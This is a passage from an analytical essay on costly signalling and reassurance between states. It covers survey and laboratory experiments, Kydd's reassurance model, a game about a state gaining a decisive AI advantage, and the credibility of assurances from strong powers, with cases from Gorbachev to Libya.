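High sunk costs raised the rating by 0.85 points over a costless threat, and high tied-hands costs raised it by 0.46. The increase for installment costs could have been due to chance. For all three kinds, a low-cost signal was no more convincing than a costless one, which fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted gesture may reveal a lack of resolve. With reducible costs, by contrast, a cost of only 2 raised the rating by 0.93 points, and a cost of 10 raised it by 1.84. Quek suspects that people find it natural for a state to carry out a threat to get its money back.

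Reducible costs may not be the strongest signal. The four threats with zero cost should have been rated the same, but their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, presumably because the wording differed. Reducible costs gained the most partly because they started with the lowest rating, and at a cost of 10 they were rated almost the same as tied hands. The respondents were also observers with nothing at stake. In an earlier experiment that Quek ran as a game, resolved players were more likely to sink costs, but the other players were just as likely to give way whether or not they received that signal.

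A state that backs a threat with a deposit can recover it once it has carried out the threat, but a promise not to attack has no end date. If the state got its whole deposit back after ten years, it could attack in the eleventh without forfeiting anything. It would have to get the deposit back slowly, or keep adding to it, so that it always had something left to lose.

### How large should the concession be?

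A token concession proves little, because an aggressive state would make it too. Even a restrained state might be afraid to make a concession large enough to prove a great deal. Some scholars, known as offensive realists, doubt that a concession between these extremes would be useful. They think a state can hardly ever be confident about another's intentions and has to assume the worst.

Andrew Kydd (2000) answers them with a formal theory of reassurance. He found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out his model with simple payoffs. Two states each choose whether to cooperate or defect, see what the other did, and then choose again. Neither knows whether the other is restrained or aggressive.

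In the second round, a state of either type gets 0 if both states defect and −1 if it cooperates while the other defects, since neither type likes being exploited. A restrained state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other state, whereas an aggressive state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation. The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by α, which represents how much is at stake in that round.

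Let t be each state's initial belief that the other is restrained. With these payoffs, and t below one half, the types can separate in the first round if

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

If α is below the lower limit, an aggressive state will cooperate in the first round so that it can betray its partner when more is at stake. If α is above the upper limit, a restrained state has too much to lose if the other state is aggressive. When t is one third, the limits are about 0.67 and 2. The table shows what each type can expect at three levels of α if the other side takes early cooperation as proof of restraint.

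| Stakes in round one (α) | Restrained state: cooperate / defect | Aggressive state: cooperate / defect | Who makes the gesture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.27 | Both would, so it proves nothing |
| 1 | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.67 | Only the restrained state |
| 3 | 0.67 / 1.00 | −0.33 / 2.00 | Neither |

Some range of stakes remains however small t is. Yoder and Haynes quote Kydd's conclusion that genuine security seekers can cooperate however mistrustful they are at first. A more distrustful pair has to begin with a smaller concession. But the range narrows quickly as t falls. When t is 0.1, α has to lie between 0.2 and 0.25, and governments can't measure what a concession is worth to an adversary that precisely.

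The model also assumes that cooperating exposes both types to the same danger. A state with a decisive lead may be able to make many concessions without real danger, in which case an aggressive state could make them too.

### Gorbachev's cuts

In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions, along with assault-landing and river-crossing units, from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary.

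Kydd applies his theory to Gorbachev's efforts at reassurance, and it fits Gorbachev's cuts to tanks and river-crossing units near the border with West Germany well. The Soviet Union would have needed these forces for a surprise attack on western Europe, so a leader planning one would have been very reluctant to lose them. A leader who only wanted to be safe could make this serious concession, because he still had a nuclear arsenal and a very large army to defend the country.

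In Quek's terms, Gorbachev's speech was closer to a promise of installments than to a sunk cost, because he had announced the withdrawals but not yet carried them out. Western governments could treat the speech with some caution in December and become more confident as the divisions left.

It is harder to say how much of the later trust came from the cuts. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, argues that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of developing trust, but the trust had several possible sources. The Soviet economy was struggling, and an aggressive leader who could no longer afford his army might have cut it too. Gorbachev was also loosening political controls at home, which gave foreign governments other evidence of his intentions. And he led a declining state, so his example is better evidence of how a weakening power can reassure its rivals than of how a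 rising one can.

### Testing reassurance in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes turned Kydd's model into an experiment with 321 participants at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. They paired the participants at random and told each one their own type and the probability that the other player was restrained, which was one third, one half or two thirds. Each pair played two rounds for small sums of money. Between rounds, the players guessed each other's type and said how sure they were.

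The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd predicted. When little was at stake in the first round, fewer than 60% of cooperative signals came from restrained players, so cooperating revealed little about whether a player was restrained. At the highest stakes, nearly 85% came from restrained players, but those players were much less willing to risk cooperating. Pairs of restrained players were most likely to end up cooperating at intermediate stakes.

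Pairs of restrained players cooperated much less often than the model predicted. They should always have cooperated in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust that the researchers used. At the level of stakes that produced the most cooperation, they did so just over 40% of the time, averaged over the three levels of trust. Even when players began with a two-thirds chance of facing a restrained partner, the highest rate was 54%. When that chance was one third, 60 to 80% of restrained pairs failed to cooperate at intermediate stakes. Initial distrust therefore mattered more in practice than Kydd's conclusion suggests, although the narrowing range in his model gives some reason to expect this.

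Excessive pessimism seems to explain part of the shortfall. Restrained players defected 43.4% of the time in the first round even when cooperating was the better choice. With high trust and α at 0.6, defecting gave them an expected 65 cents, compared with 91 cents for cooperating. The restrained players who defected correctly identified the other player's type 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is wrong about what rational states must do, but may describe how some people think.

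Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that students may be a poor guide to how governments behave. Still, these students knew the exact payoffs and odds, which no government knows when it assesses a rival.

### How the other side reads the signal

Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun argue in *The Price of Peace* (2020) that the cost of a signal depends partly on who observes it, whereas most models of signalling treat cost as a property of the signal itself. People tend to accept information that fits their wider beliefs and dismiss information that doesn't, so one observer may see a concession as a real sacrifice while another sees it as a trick.

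Even perfectly rational observers would disagree somewhat. Suppose a restrained state is three times as likely as an aggressive one to make a certain concession. An observer who was 50% confident of the state's restraint should become 75% confident, and one who was 10% confident should become 25% confident. Further concessions would bring their views closer together. If rivals have the bias that Kertzer and colleagues describe, the sender faces a harder problem, because the sceptics who most need reassurance may explain away the concession and become no more confident at all.

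People also seem to give bad news more weight than good news. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022), a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found that respondents took another state's aggressive actions as evidence of deep hostility but were sceptical of conciliatory ones. A leading state could therefore undo much of the effect of years of conciliatory gestures with one aggressive move, even a mistaken one.

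*Can Rising Powers Reassure?* (Powers and Strange, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the position of a leading state. Powers and Strange described an imaginary non-democratic country that was on course to be much more powerful in 25 years. They asked 813 Americans who worked at foreign policy think tanks and advocacy groups, and 551 members of the American public, whether they considered it a threat. The researchers varied both the country's deeds and its words. Its foreign aid programme either followed or broke international good practice, and its leaders expressed either satisfaction or dissatisfaction with how the main international economic institutions are run.

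Deeds affected perceptions of threat more than words did. Among the professionals, 56.2% saw the country as a threat to American national security when its aid programme broke the norms, compared with 29.5% when it followed them. Words lowered the figure only from 46.2% to 39.2%. Members of the public responded similarly, though the gap between the effects of deeds and words was smaller.

Soothing speeches reduced the share of professionals who saw the country as a threat by 14.9 percentage points when it behaved well, but made no detectable difference to how threatening it seemed when it behaved badly. Such speeches may therefore be useful if they explain conduct that people can already see. They had no detectable effect on whether respondents would let the country have more influence in international institutions, whereas good conduct raised support for this among the professionals by 24.1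 points.

Even when the country behaved well, 43% of the professionals expected it to try to change international rules in ways that would hurt the United States. This caution seems sensible, because good conduct in foreign aid is weak evidence of military restraint. Hiring local workers and publishing accounts takes away nothing a country would need for an attack, and an aggressive state could easily do both.

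## Do costly signals still work when the advantage is decisive?

Gorbachev's cuts could reassure the West because the Soviet Union would have struggled to attack without the tanks and river-crossing units he gave up. But a state that expects a decisive advantage within a few years could scrap whole divisions today and still expect to dominate its rival later, so even an aggressive leader would lose little by doing so.

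Patell and Guest model this situation as a game in the appendices to their paper. They adapt Fearon's signalling model so that the leading state tries to prove restraint instead of resolve, and they draw on Powell's work to represent the shift in power.

### The game

The leading state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, and it moves first by sending a signal of any size it chooses. The rival knows only the odds of facing each type. It sees the signal and either attacks or waits. An attack ends the game. If the rival waits, the leading state acquires a decisive advantage and then either exploits it or leaves it unused.

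The outcome depends on four quantities:

- c is what a preventive war costs each side.
- V_D is what an aggressive leader gains by exploiting the advantage. A restrained leader gains nothing from it.
- V_B is what the rival loses if the leading state exploits the advantage. It is larger than c, so a rival that is sure of exploitation will attack.
- m is the cost attached to the signal.

Patell and Guest work in symbols, but invented numbers make the results easier to follow. Suppose c is 10, V_D is 60 and V_B is 100, and peace with the advantage unused is worth 0 to both sides. The table shows what the leading state gets with each of Quek's four kinds of cost. "Gain" means 60 if the leading state is aggressive and 0 if it is restrained.

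| Kind of cost | Rival attacks | Leader exploits the advantage | Leader leaves it unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | −10 − m | gain − m | −m |
| Installment | −10 | gain − m | −m |
| Tied hands | −10 | gain − m | 0 |
| Reducible | −10 − m | gain − m | 0 |

### Costs that fall whatever the leader does

Suppose the leading state publicly burns a sum of money m. Once the state has the advantage, an aggressive leader gets 60 − m by exploiting it and −m by holding back. The money is gone either way, so the leader exploits the advantage however much the state burned. The signal could therefore help only by revealing which type of leader is willing to pay.

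A costly signal can't distinguish a restrained leader from an aggressive one here, because being believed is worth more to the aggressive leader. A restrained leader will give up as much as 10 to prevent the war, while an aggressive one will give up as much as 70 because it also expects to gain 60 later. No separating equilibrium exists, and a more decisive advantage makes the problem worse by raising only the aggressive leader's limit. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

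A rival that learns nothing from the signal has to rely on what it already believed. It will wait if it thinks the chance of facing an aggressive leader is at most 10%, because its expected loss from waiting is then no more than the 10 it would lose in a war. But it would have waited without the signal too.

### Penalties for breaking the promise

Tied hands and reducible costs work differently because the leader loses m only if it exploits the advantage (or, with a reducible cost, if the rival attacks anyway). An aggressive leader now compares 60 − m with 0. It keeps its promise if

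m ≥ V_D

which here means a penalty of at least 60. With a penalty of 59 it would still gain 1 by breaking its word. A penalty that is almost large enough therefore has no effect on this leader's behavior.

When the penalty is large enough, both types send the signal, the rival waits, and neither type exploits the advantage. In this pooling equilibrium, the rival never learns which type it faces, but it doesn't need to know because the penalty commits both types to keeping the promise, as the highest penalty did in Martin's game. The aggressive leader accepts the penalty willingly because a promise it has to keep leaves it with 0, while a war would leave it with −10.

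The equilibrium depends on how the rival would react to a smaller signal. Patell and Guest assume that the rival would expect exploitation and therefore attack. Both types always offer the full penalty, so this belief is never tested. A real government might offer too little because its legislature refused to approve more, or because nobody knew how to create a penalty that large. A rival that attacked in response might be attacking a restrained state.

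Reducible costs are also risky for the leading state. If it pays a deposit of 60 and the rival attacks anyway, it loses 70. A government that doubts its deposit will reassure the rival therefore has good reason not to pay it.

### An aggressive leader that would rather fight

Patell and Guest do find one way for the types to separate. They suppose that an aggressive leader fears leaving its advantage unused, because the rival might then develop its own powerful AI and erase the lead. If r is the loss the leader assigns to that risk, an unused advantage is now worth −r to an aggressive leader and still 0 to a restrained one.

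For the signal to reveal anything, the aggressive leader must refuse to send it and accept a war worth −10. It will do so only if neither of its options after copying the signal is better than war. Exploiting the advantage must be worth no more than −10, so the penalty has to be at least 70. Leaving the advantage unused must also be worth no more than −10, so r has to be at least 10. In symbols, the conditions are

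V_D ≤ m − c and c ≤ r

Under these conditions, tied hands and reducible costs can separate aggressive leaders from others. Sunk and installment costs still cannot, because an aggressive leader could bear them, wait and then exploit the advantage.

Some leaders may be like this. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, notes that across formal models, the greediest states consistently pursue their aims at once, even when this provokes damaging opposition. Separation would let the rival identify aggressive leaders by their failure to signal, but the rival would then attack them. If 40% of leaders were aggressive, 40% of these games would end in war.

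### Leaders who change

Signalling models usually assume that a state's type stays the same. Patell and Guest call the failure of this assumption the type shift problem. A state's type can change when a successor takes over, or when the same leader changes their mind once dominance comes within reach. No official has ever held the kind of power that a decisive advantage would bring, so the rival has no record to consult and may assume the worst.

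To capture this, they let p be the chance that a restrained leader becomes aggressive before the advantage arrives. If the rival waits and a changed leader exploits the advantage, the rival's expected loss is p × V_B. It prefers waiting to war only if

p ≤ c / V_B

With the numbers above, the limit is 10%.

Patell and Guest say that a change of leader can break the equilibrium in which both types keep their word. That happens only if the penalty is too small to deter the new leader. If the penalty is 60 and the new leader would gain 60 by breaking the promise, that leader has no more reason to break it than the previous one had. If the new leader would gain 90, the same penalty is too small. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter the most aggressive leader who might plausibly take over, and the present leader's preferences are a poor guide to how large that is.

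The risk also accumulates. If each year brings a 1% chance that such a leader comes to power, the total chance passes 10% in the eleventh year. The leader in the game decides only once whether to exploit the advantage, but a real advantage might last for decades, and every government in that time would face the same temptation.

### What the rival's doubts are worth

The rival in Patell and Guest's game is sure that the advantage is coming. They expect doubts about this to calm a real rival, but they leave those doubts out of their equations, so what follows extends their model.

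Suppose the rival thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 0.5 chance that the leading state attains it if it is possible, and a 0.4 chance that the leading state exploits it once attained. The overall chance of exploitation is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06, or 6%. If the rival would lose 100 from being exploited and 10 from a war, its expected loss from waiting is 6, so it waits.

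| Rival's beliefs | Possible | Attained | Exploited | Expected loss from waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong doubts | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6 | Waits |
| Strong doubts, but V_B is 200 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 12 | Attacks |
| Signs of a breakthrough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 32.4 | Attacks |
| Signs of a breakthrough, with a more credible promise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 9.7 | Waits |

Before the rival sees signs of a breakthrough, the promise hardly matters, because the rival would wait even if it thought a leading state with the advantage was 66% likely to exploit it. Once the rival sees those signs, the promise has to lower that estimate to about 12% for it to keep waiting.

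A rival can reasonably doubt that a lead in AI will prove decisive. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. They also cite Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent attacker, and others' view that espionage would soon erode any lead. But they think a preventive attack would become especially likely if the other side's AI systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better successors. If a leading state relies on its rival's doubts, those doubts may disappear just as the advantage becomes apparent, when the leading state has little time to create a penalty for breaking its promise.

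The middle probability in the table is also too simple, because a lead can be large or small. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers whether China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States developed superintelligence first. That depends on the capability gap. A one-week lead would not automatically make the United States supreme, and China would probably keep its power if its systems stayed nearly as good as American ones. In the game, a smaller gap means a smaller V_B. If the rival stood to lose 20 instead of 100, it would wait at any chance of exploitation up to 50%.

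Doubt doesn't always prevent war, however, because states may strike without conclusive evidence, as Debs and Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014). Here, an 11% chance of exploitation is enough for the rival to attack, so it might go to war even though it thinks exploitation is unlikely.

### Does the penalty survive the shift in power?

The game treats the penalty, m, as fixed. The rival sees a penalty of 60 before the advantage arrives, and the leader still faces a penalty of 60 afterwards. Patell and Guest recognise that this may be wrong and call the difficulty the power shift problem. If powerful AI brought enormous economic growth, for example, a deposit that looked huge when the state paid it might look trivial a few years later.

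Suppose only a quarter of the penalty remains effective after the shift. The leading state would then have to accept an initial penalty of 240 to still face one of 60 afterward. If the advantage let it escape the penalty entirely, no initial penalty would be large enough.

A large penalty may also hurt an honest state. In the game, a restrained leader loses nothing by tying its hands, but Yoder doubts that this is common when a state is trying to reassure. If a leader bound itself by publicly embracing pacifism, for instance, voters would also hold it back in disputes with hostile third countries. If binding itself lowers a restrained leader's payoff by more than 10, that leader would rather face the war.

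The power shift also means that the rival learns less from watching the rising state's behavior. Yoder notes that in the early 2000s China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the existing order. American observers still found its intentions hard to read, because even a hostile China would have cooperated so that it could keep growing.

Bad behavior can mislead too. In the late nineteenth century, the United States quarreled repeatedly with Britain over Western Hemisphere issues that Americans cared about far more than the British did. The United States won these disputes as it grew stronger, and the two countries' aims on larger questions proved mostly compatible. A British observer who predicted American policy from these quarrels would have been too pessimistic.

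### Would an attack remove the threat?

In the game, a rival that attacks loses 10 and never has to worry about the advantage again. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a real attack would be so effective. They think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop an AI programme. A state could also strike data centres, but the two countries furthest ahead in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons.

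A less reliable attack makes waiting more attractive. Suppose an attack fails half the time, and a failed attack doesn't change the chance that the leading state exploits its advantage. The rival's limit then rises from 10% to 20%. If a failed attack made exploitation certain, the limit would rise to 60%, because attacking would bring an expected loss of 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 60.

A higher cost of war has a similar effect. Between nuclear powers, c is an average over everything that might follow an attack. If a full nuclear war would cost the rival 100, a 10% chance of one adds 10 to c, and a 50% chance adds 50. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with the other over activity that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive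 advantage.

### Why Kydd's signals can work

Patell and Guest's results seem hard to reconcile with Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), which concludes that costly signals can reassure. Yoder and Haynes explain that the difference is that an aggressive state in Kydd's game gives up an immediate chance to exploit its partner if it pretends to be benign.

In Patell and Guest's game, an aggressive leader has nothing to seize before it gains the advantage. Refusing to signal only gets it a war, and a sunk cost is as large for it as for a restrained leader, so it has no reason not to pretend to be restrained.

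An upfront signal could in principle work again if it hurt an aggressive leader much more than a restrained one. A restrained leader will accept a loss of up to 10 to avoid war, and an aggressive one up to 70, so the signal would have to hurt the aggressive leader at least seven times as much. If V_D were 600 instead of 60, it would have to hurt 61 times as much. Few concessions are likely to affect the two leaders so differently.

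Kydd's own conditions lead to a similar conclusion. When the rival's initial trust is one third, an early gesture separates trustworthy states from aggressive ones only if its stakes are at least two-thirds as large as the later ones. Hardly anything a state could risk beforehand would be worth two-thirds of a decisive advantage. If the early stakes were a hundredth of the later ones, an aggressive state would cooperate at first unless the rival's trust had started at or below half of one per cent. Kydd is right that some level of early stakes will separate the two types, but a state facing this shift in power may have nothing that large to offer.

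Foreclosure avoids the difficulty because it would reduce V_D to zero. It wouldn't reveal the leader's type, since an aggressive leader might still accept it to prevent a war.

The rival can also make pretending less attractive. Yoder suggests that a declining state could retrench from a region, which would tempt an aggressive riser to move early and reveal its aims. The declining state could also contain the riser to a limited degree however well the riser behaves, an idea that *Hedging for Better Bets* develops formally (Yoder 2019). Suppose an aggressive state could grab something worth 4 now, or pretend to be restrained and gain 9 later. It would pretend. If moderate containment cut the later gain to 3 whatever the state did, it would do better to grab the 4 now, so a state that still held back would give real evidence of restraint.

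Patell and Guest's rival can only attack or wait, with no option in between. Schram and Yoder argue in *Putting Yourself Out There* that limited conflict can prevent a larger one and help potential enemies build trust. Yoder notes that the United States took this kind of middle course in response to China's rise, competing and hedging but not starting a preventive war.

Containment would have to be much more effective against a decisive advantage. If the leading state could gain 60 later but only 4 now, an aggressive leader would stop pretending only if the rival removed more than nine-tenths of the later gain, and a rival able to do that would have little need of a promise.

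## Does greater strength make assurances less believable?

The United States has had the world's strongest armed forces since 1945, yet most of its threats have failed. *When Do Threats Work?* estimates that they have succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on how one counts. Stronger states in general have got what they demanded only 36% of the time.

These figures are about threats, but as Schelling argued, a threat works only if the target believes that giving in will spare it. If strong states' threats fail because targets don't believe this, a state with a decisive military advantage would have serious trouble making its promises believable, since it would be stronger than any of those states.

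### Why resist a threat that you believe?

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro 2021) argues that greater strength makes a state's assurances less believable. A strong state expects to win a war, so it is more willing to fight one, and this makes its threats easier to believe. But it is just as strong after its target gives in and can return with a second demand, so the target may see the first demand as the start of a series. A target that expects to suffer whatever it does gains nothing by complying and may as well refuse.

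A simple inequality captures the reasoning. Let r be the chance that the stronger state punishes a target that resists, and a the chance that it punishes a target that complies. If the punishment would cost the target H and the concession would cost it S, the target should comply only if

(r − a) × H > S

The credibility of the threat matters only relative to that of the assurance. In the table, H is 100 and S is 30, and all the numbers are invented.

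| Power of the threatening state | r | a | (r − a) × H | Target's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.30 | 0.05 | 25 | Resist |
| Strong | 0.80 | 0.20 | 60 | Comply |
| Overwhelming | 0.98 | 0.75 | 23 | Resist |

The target doubts the modest state's threat and the overwhelming state's assurance, so both states fail. Cebul and colleagues think the net effect of more power depends on whether it makes the threat more credible faster than it makes the assurance less credible. Once a threat is nearly certain to be carried out, extra strength adds almost nothing to its credibility but can still make the assurance less believable. A decisive advantage would put a state in that position.

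In Powell's model, the promise fails because power is about to shift. It can also fail when the balance is stable, if one side is much stronger. In October 1950, American forces in Korea crossed the 38th parallel, which divided the North from the South. The political scientist Thomas Christensen, whom Cebul and colleagues cite, argues that this convinced Mao Zedong that war with the United States was coming whatever China did. Mao dismissed later American promises of restraint, and China entered the war.

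### Asking Americans to imagine a stronger China

Cebul and colleagues tested their argument in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Each respondent played an adviser to the president in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China says it looks forward to peaceful relations once the dispute is over, but threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses. The president's experts take the threat to mean harassing American patrols until they leave the waters near China.

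The researchers randomly varied two details of what the experts said. The first was whether China or the United States had military superiority in the area and would win a fight there. The second was whether China had kept to a 2020 deal with Vietnam that divided another disputed island chain, or had pressed Vietnam to renegotiate it.

Respondents then rated how likely China was to challenge the American military presence if the United States refused the demand, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States gave way. Both ratings used a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", scored 0 to 4 in the table. Respondents also chose one of four responses to the demand, from accepting it to rejecting it even if more than 100 Americans died.

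| Change in the story | Confidence in China's assurance | Belief in China's threat | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is stronger, not the United States | −0.18 | +0.40 | −0.18 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | +0.34 | No detectable effect | −0.29 |

These effects are small. Chinese superiority lowered average confidence in the assurance from 1.99 to 1.81, equivalent to about one respondent in six answering one step lower, and accounts for only 0.6% of the variation in answers. This is also the least secure of the main results. When Cebul and colleagues apply a strict correction for running several tests in their supplementary tables, the effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance unless they also control for characteristics such as age and party. The effect of China's record with Vietnam is nearly twice as large and easily meets that threshold.

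The experiment therefore supports the premise that strength makes assurances less believable, but it doesn't show that strength makes threats fail. Respondents were less willing to resist a stronger China, because its superiority added more to the credibility of its threat than it took from the credibility of its assurance. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent thought China only "as likely as not" to carry out its threat, so extra strength could still make the threat much more believable. A state with a decisive advantage would have much less room to gain credibility this way.

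In the hypothetical scenario, China's record of keeping a bargain over some islands made its assurance more believable without making its threat less believable, so a strong state may not have to choose between looking restrained and looking resolute. The researchers found no sign that the record mattered more or less when China was stronger. But China's superiority was regional, and the United States was never in danger of destruction. Such a record might count for much less if the rival's survival were at stake.

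The survey's respondents were ordinary Americans, but Cebul and colleagues argue that if the public cares about assurances, officials probably do too. In their view, officials are more patient than the public and better at thinking several moves ahead, so they should worry more about what happens after a concession. The 296 respondents who were over 40 and had a college degree provide some support for this. Among them, China's good record raised confidence in its assurance by 0.49 rather than 0.34, and China's superiority had no clear effect on willingness to resist.

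But respondents with degrees who are at least forty are still not foreign ministers. The survey can show which way people tend to reason when they have a few clear facts and nothing to lose, but not how strongly a government would react, particularly one whose leaders might die if they guessed wrong.

### Other reasons why strong states fail

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) explains the poor record of strong states differently. A weak state that gives in may get a reputation for doing so, which will invite more demands. The stronger state could compensate for this harm by demanding less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that strong states tend to underestimate the harm and so offer too little. His example is Finland's refusal to yield to the Soviet Union in 1939, which Fearon attributed to the disputed territory's effect on the military balance.

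Sechser argues that a target resists because it hopes to prevent later demands, while Cebul and colleagues argue that it resists because it expects those demands anyway. Cebul and colleagues report that a later study by Sechser found targets more likely to resist a challenger that was nearby, had been aggressive towards them before or could project its power further. Both explanations fit this pattern, and Sechser acknowledged that his data could not show that doubts about assurances caused it.

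A reputation for toughness helps a state only if it survives and if fighting back would hurt the attacker enough to deter the next demand. A rival facing a decisive advantage may be unable to survive or to do that much harm, in which case it has little reason to resist for the sake of its reputation. It may still resist, or attack first, because it expects the worst whatever it does.

A third explanation, from Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's book *Cheap Threats* (2016), is that drones, contractors and allies have made force so cheap for the United States that threatening to use it no longer demonstrates resolve. In a review, *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser finds this odd, because if force is so cheap, adversaries should have no reason to doubt that the United States will use it. He thinks they doubt it because long ground wars remain expensive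 and they know that the United States would rather not fight them.

The end of the Cold War is a rough test of these ideas, and Monteiro and his co-authors think it made American assurances harder to believe. While the two superpowers could destroy each other, each could expect the other to hold back. Once the Soviet Union was gone, the United States could punish almost any country that lacked nuclear weapons at little risk to itself. It turned from deterring attacks to making states change their behavior, and no other state was strong enough to stop it from breaking its word.

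If they are right, American threats should have become less successful after the Cold War. In Chamberlain's data, the success rate fell from 55% during the Cold War to 25% afterwards. But Sechser disputes three of her Cold War successes, and without them the earlier rate is only 27%, which would mean that becoming the sole great power made almost no difference. There are only 19 cases, eight of them after the Cold War, so reclassifying one or two could bring the difference back.

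A low success rate is weak evidence for any of these theories, because governments that expect to back down often do so before anyone threatens them openly. The recorded cases therefore mostly involve stubborn governments.

### Punishing a state that has complied

Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls the central difficulty the assurance dilemma. Whatever a state does to make its threats more credible tends to make its assurances less so. He went on to develop the idea in a book, whose introduction is *When Do Threats Work?*

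An obvious objection to this idea is that punishment costs money and can get people killed, so a state that already has what it wanted should have no reason to punish. Pauly gives several reasons why it might, and illustrates them in the book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*.

The state may never have meant the offer. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush told the Taliban government of Afghanistan to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders or share their fate. He later explained that exposing the Taliban's defiance would help justify a military strike.

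A dominant state may also have more than one quarrel with the target. In the 1970s and 1980s, foreign governments pressed South Africa both to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and to end apartheid. South African leaders concluded that giving way on nuclear weapons would bring no relief from sanctions while apartheid continued, and they built the bombs. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues, but Congress then passed comprehensive sanctions over apartheid.

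A concession can also reveal something that leads to new demands. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq destroyed its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it admitted only what it thought its enemies already knew. Over the decade, its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iraq's own conduct is part of the explanation, because a government that confesses only when caught gives others good reason to suspect that it is still hiding something.

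Finally, the people who make the promise may not control the punishment. In 1940 a German commander outside Rotterdam threatened to bomb the city unless it surrendered. The city surrendered, but his order to call off the raid arrived too late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of ordnance. More often the danger is an ally or a legislature that wants more than the negotiators do and can impose its own penalties.

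Pauly recommends a remedy for each of the last three problems. A state can attach a separate punishment to each demand, so that each concession brings some relief. It can show the target what it already knows, and it can win over or shut out anyone who might wreck the bargain. These remedies will not help a state that is lying. American governments also seem to give assurances little thought. *When Do Threats Work?* reports that their published national security strategies since 1987 contain, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

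A leading state that wanted only peace from its rival could avoid much of the dilemma, because it would not need the rival to fear it. But most leading states would probably also want to protect their allies, stop the rival from stealing their technology and perhaps limit its weapons, and they would use threats to do it.

A target that no longer believes assurances may go to war rather than just refuse demands. In 1941 the United States, which supplied about 80% of Japan's oil, used an oil embargo to press Japan to stop expanding in Asia. According to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Japan offered significant concessions in late August, and President Roosevelt replied with two more conditions. In November, when Japan was again ready to make concessions, he added ten more demands. Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and chose a war they knew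 they would probably lose.

Even Pauly doesn't think this fully explains the attack. Japan had spent a decade conquering its neighbours, and a less militaristic government might have accepted the terms that Japan's leaders found intolerable. But their reasoning resembles that of a rival considering preventive war. Japan's oil was running down, so if it was going to fight, it had to fight soon.

### Libya, 2003 to 2011

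Libya decided to give up its nuclear programme nine months after the American invasion of Iraq, and some people credit the invasion for that decision. On Pauly's account, the invasion made Qaddafi readier to consider a deal but also more suspicious of a double-cross. The capture of Saddam Hussein in December deepened that suspicion, and Qaddafi asked for more assurance each time the threat became more believable.

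American and British officials worked for months to reassure Qaddafi. They kept out people who might have wrecked the talks. They also shared intelligence from inside the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who had sold Libya nuclear technology, to show Qaddafi that a confession would add little to what they already knew. Cebul and colleagues note that he kept asking for, and getting, promises that Washington would not try to remove him from power.

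In February 2011 Libyans rose against Qaddafi, and his forces tried to crush them. William Burns, an American diplomat, called Musa Kusa, his Libyan counterpart in earlier negotiations, to warn him that this would not end well. Kusa said he knew. In March the UN Security Council authorised the use of force to protect civilians. American, British and other aircraft attacked Qaddafi's forces, and in October rebels captured and killed him.

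Pauly counts this as a broken promise, while Cebul and colleagues say only that the United States "arguably" went back on its word. The intervention can be defended as unrelated to nuclear weapons, since Qaddafi was killing his own people and nobody had promised to tolerate that. That is a reasonable defence of the Western governments, but it would hardly reassure another government in Qaddafi's position. If an assurance lapses whenever the stronger state finds a new and serious grievance, it protects the weaker state only while the two get along.

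North Korea drew that conclusion. In 2018 John Bolton, the American national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for North Korean disarmament. North Korean state media replied that the United States had "coaxed" Libya to disarm "and then swallowed it up by force". The reply probably exaggerates what Qaddafi gave up, since his programme was at an early stage and might never have produced a bomb.

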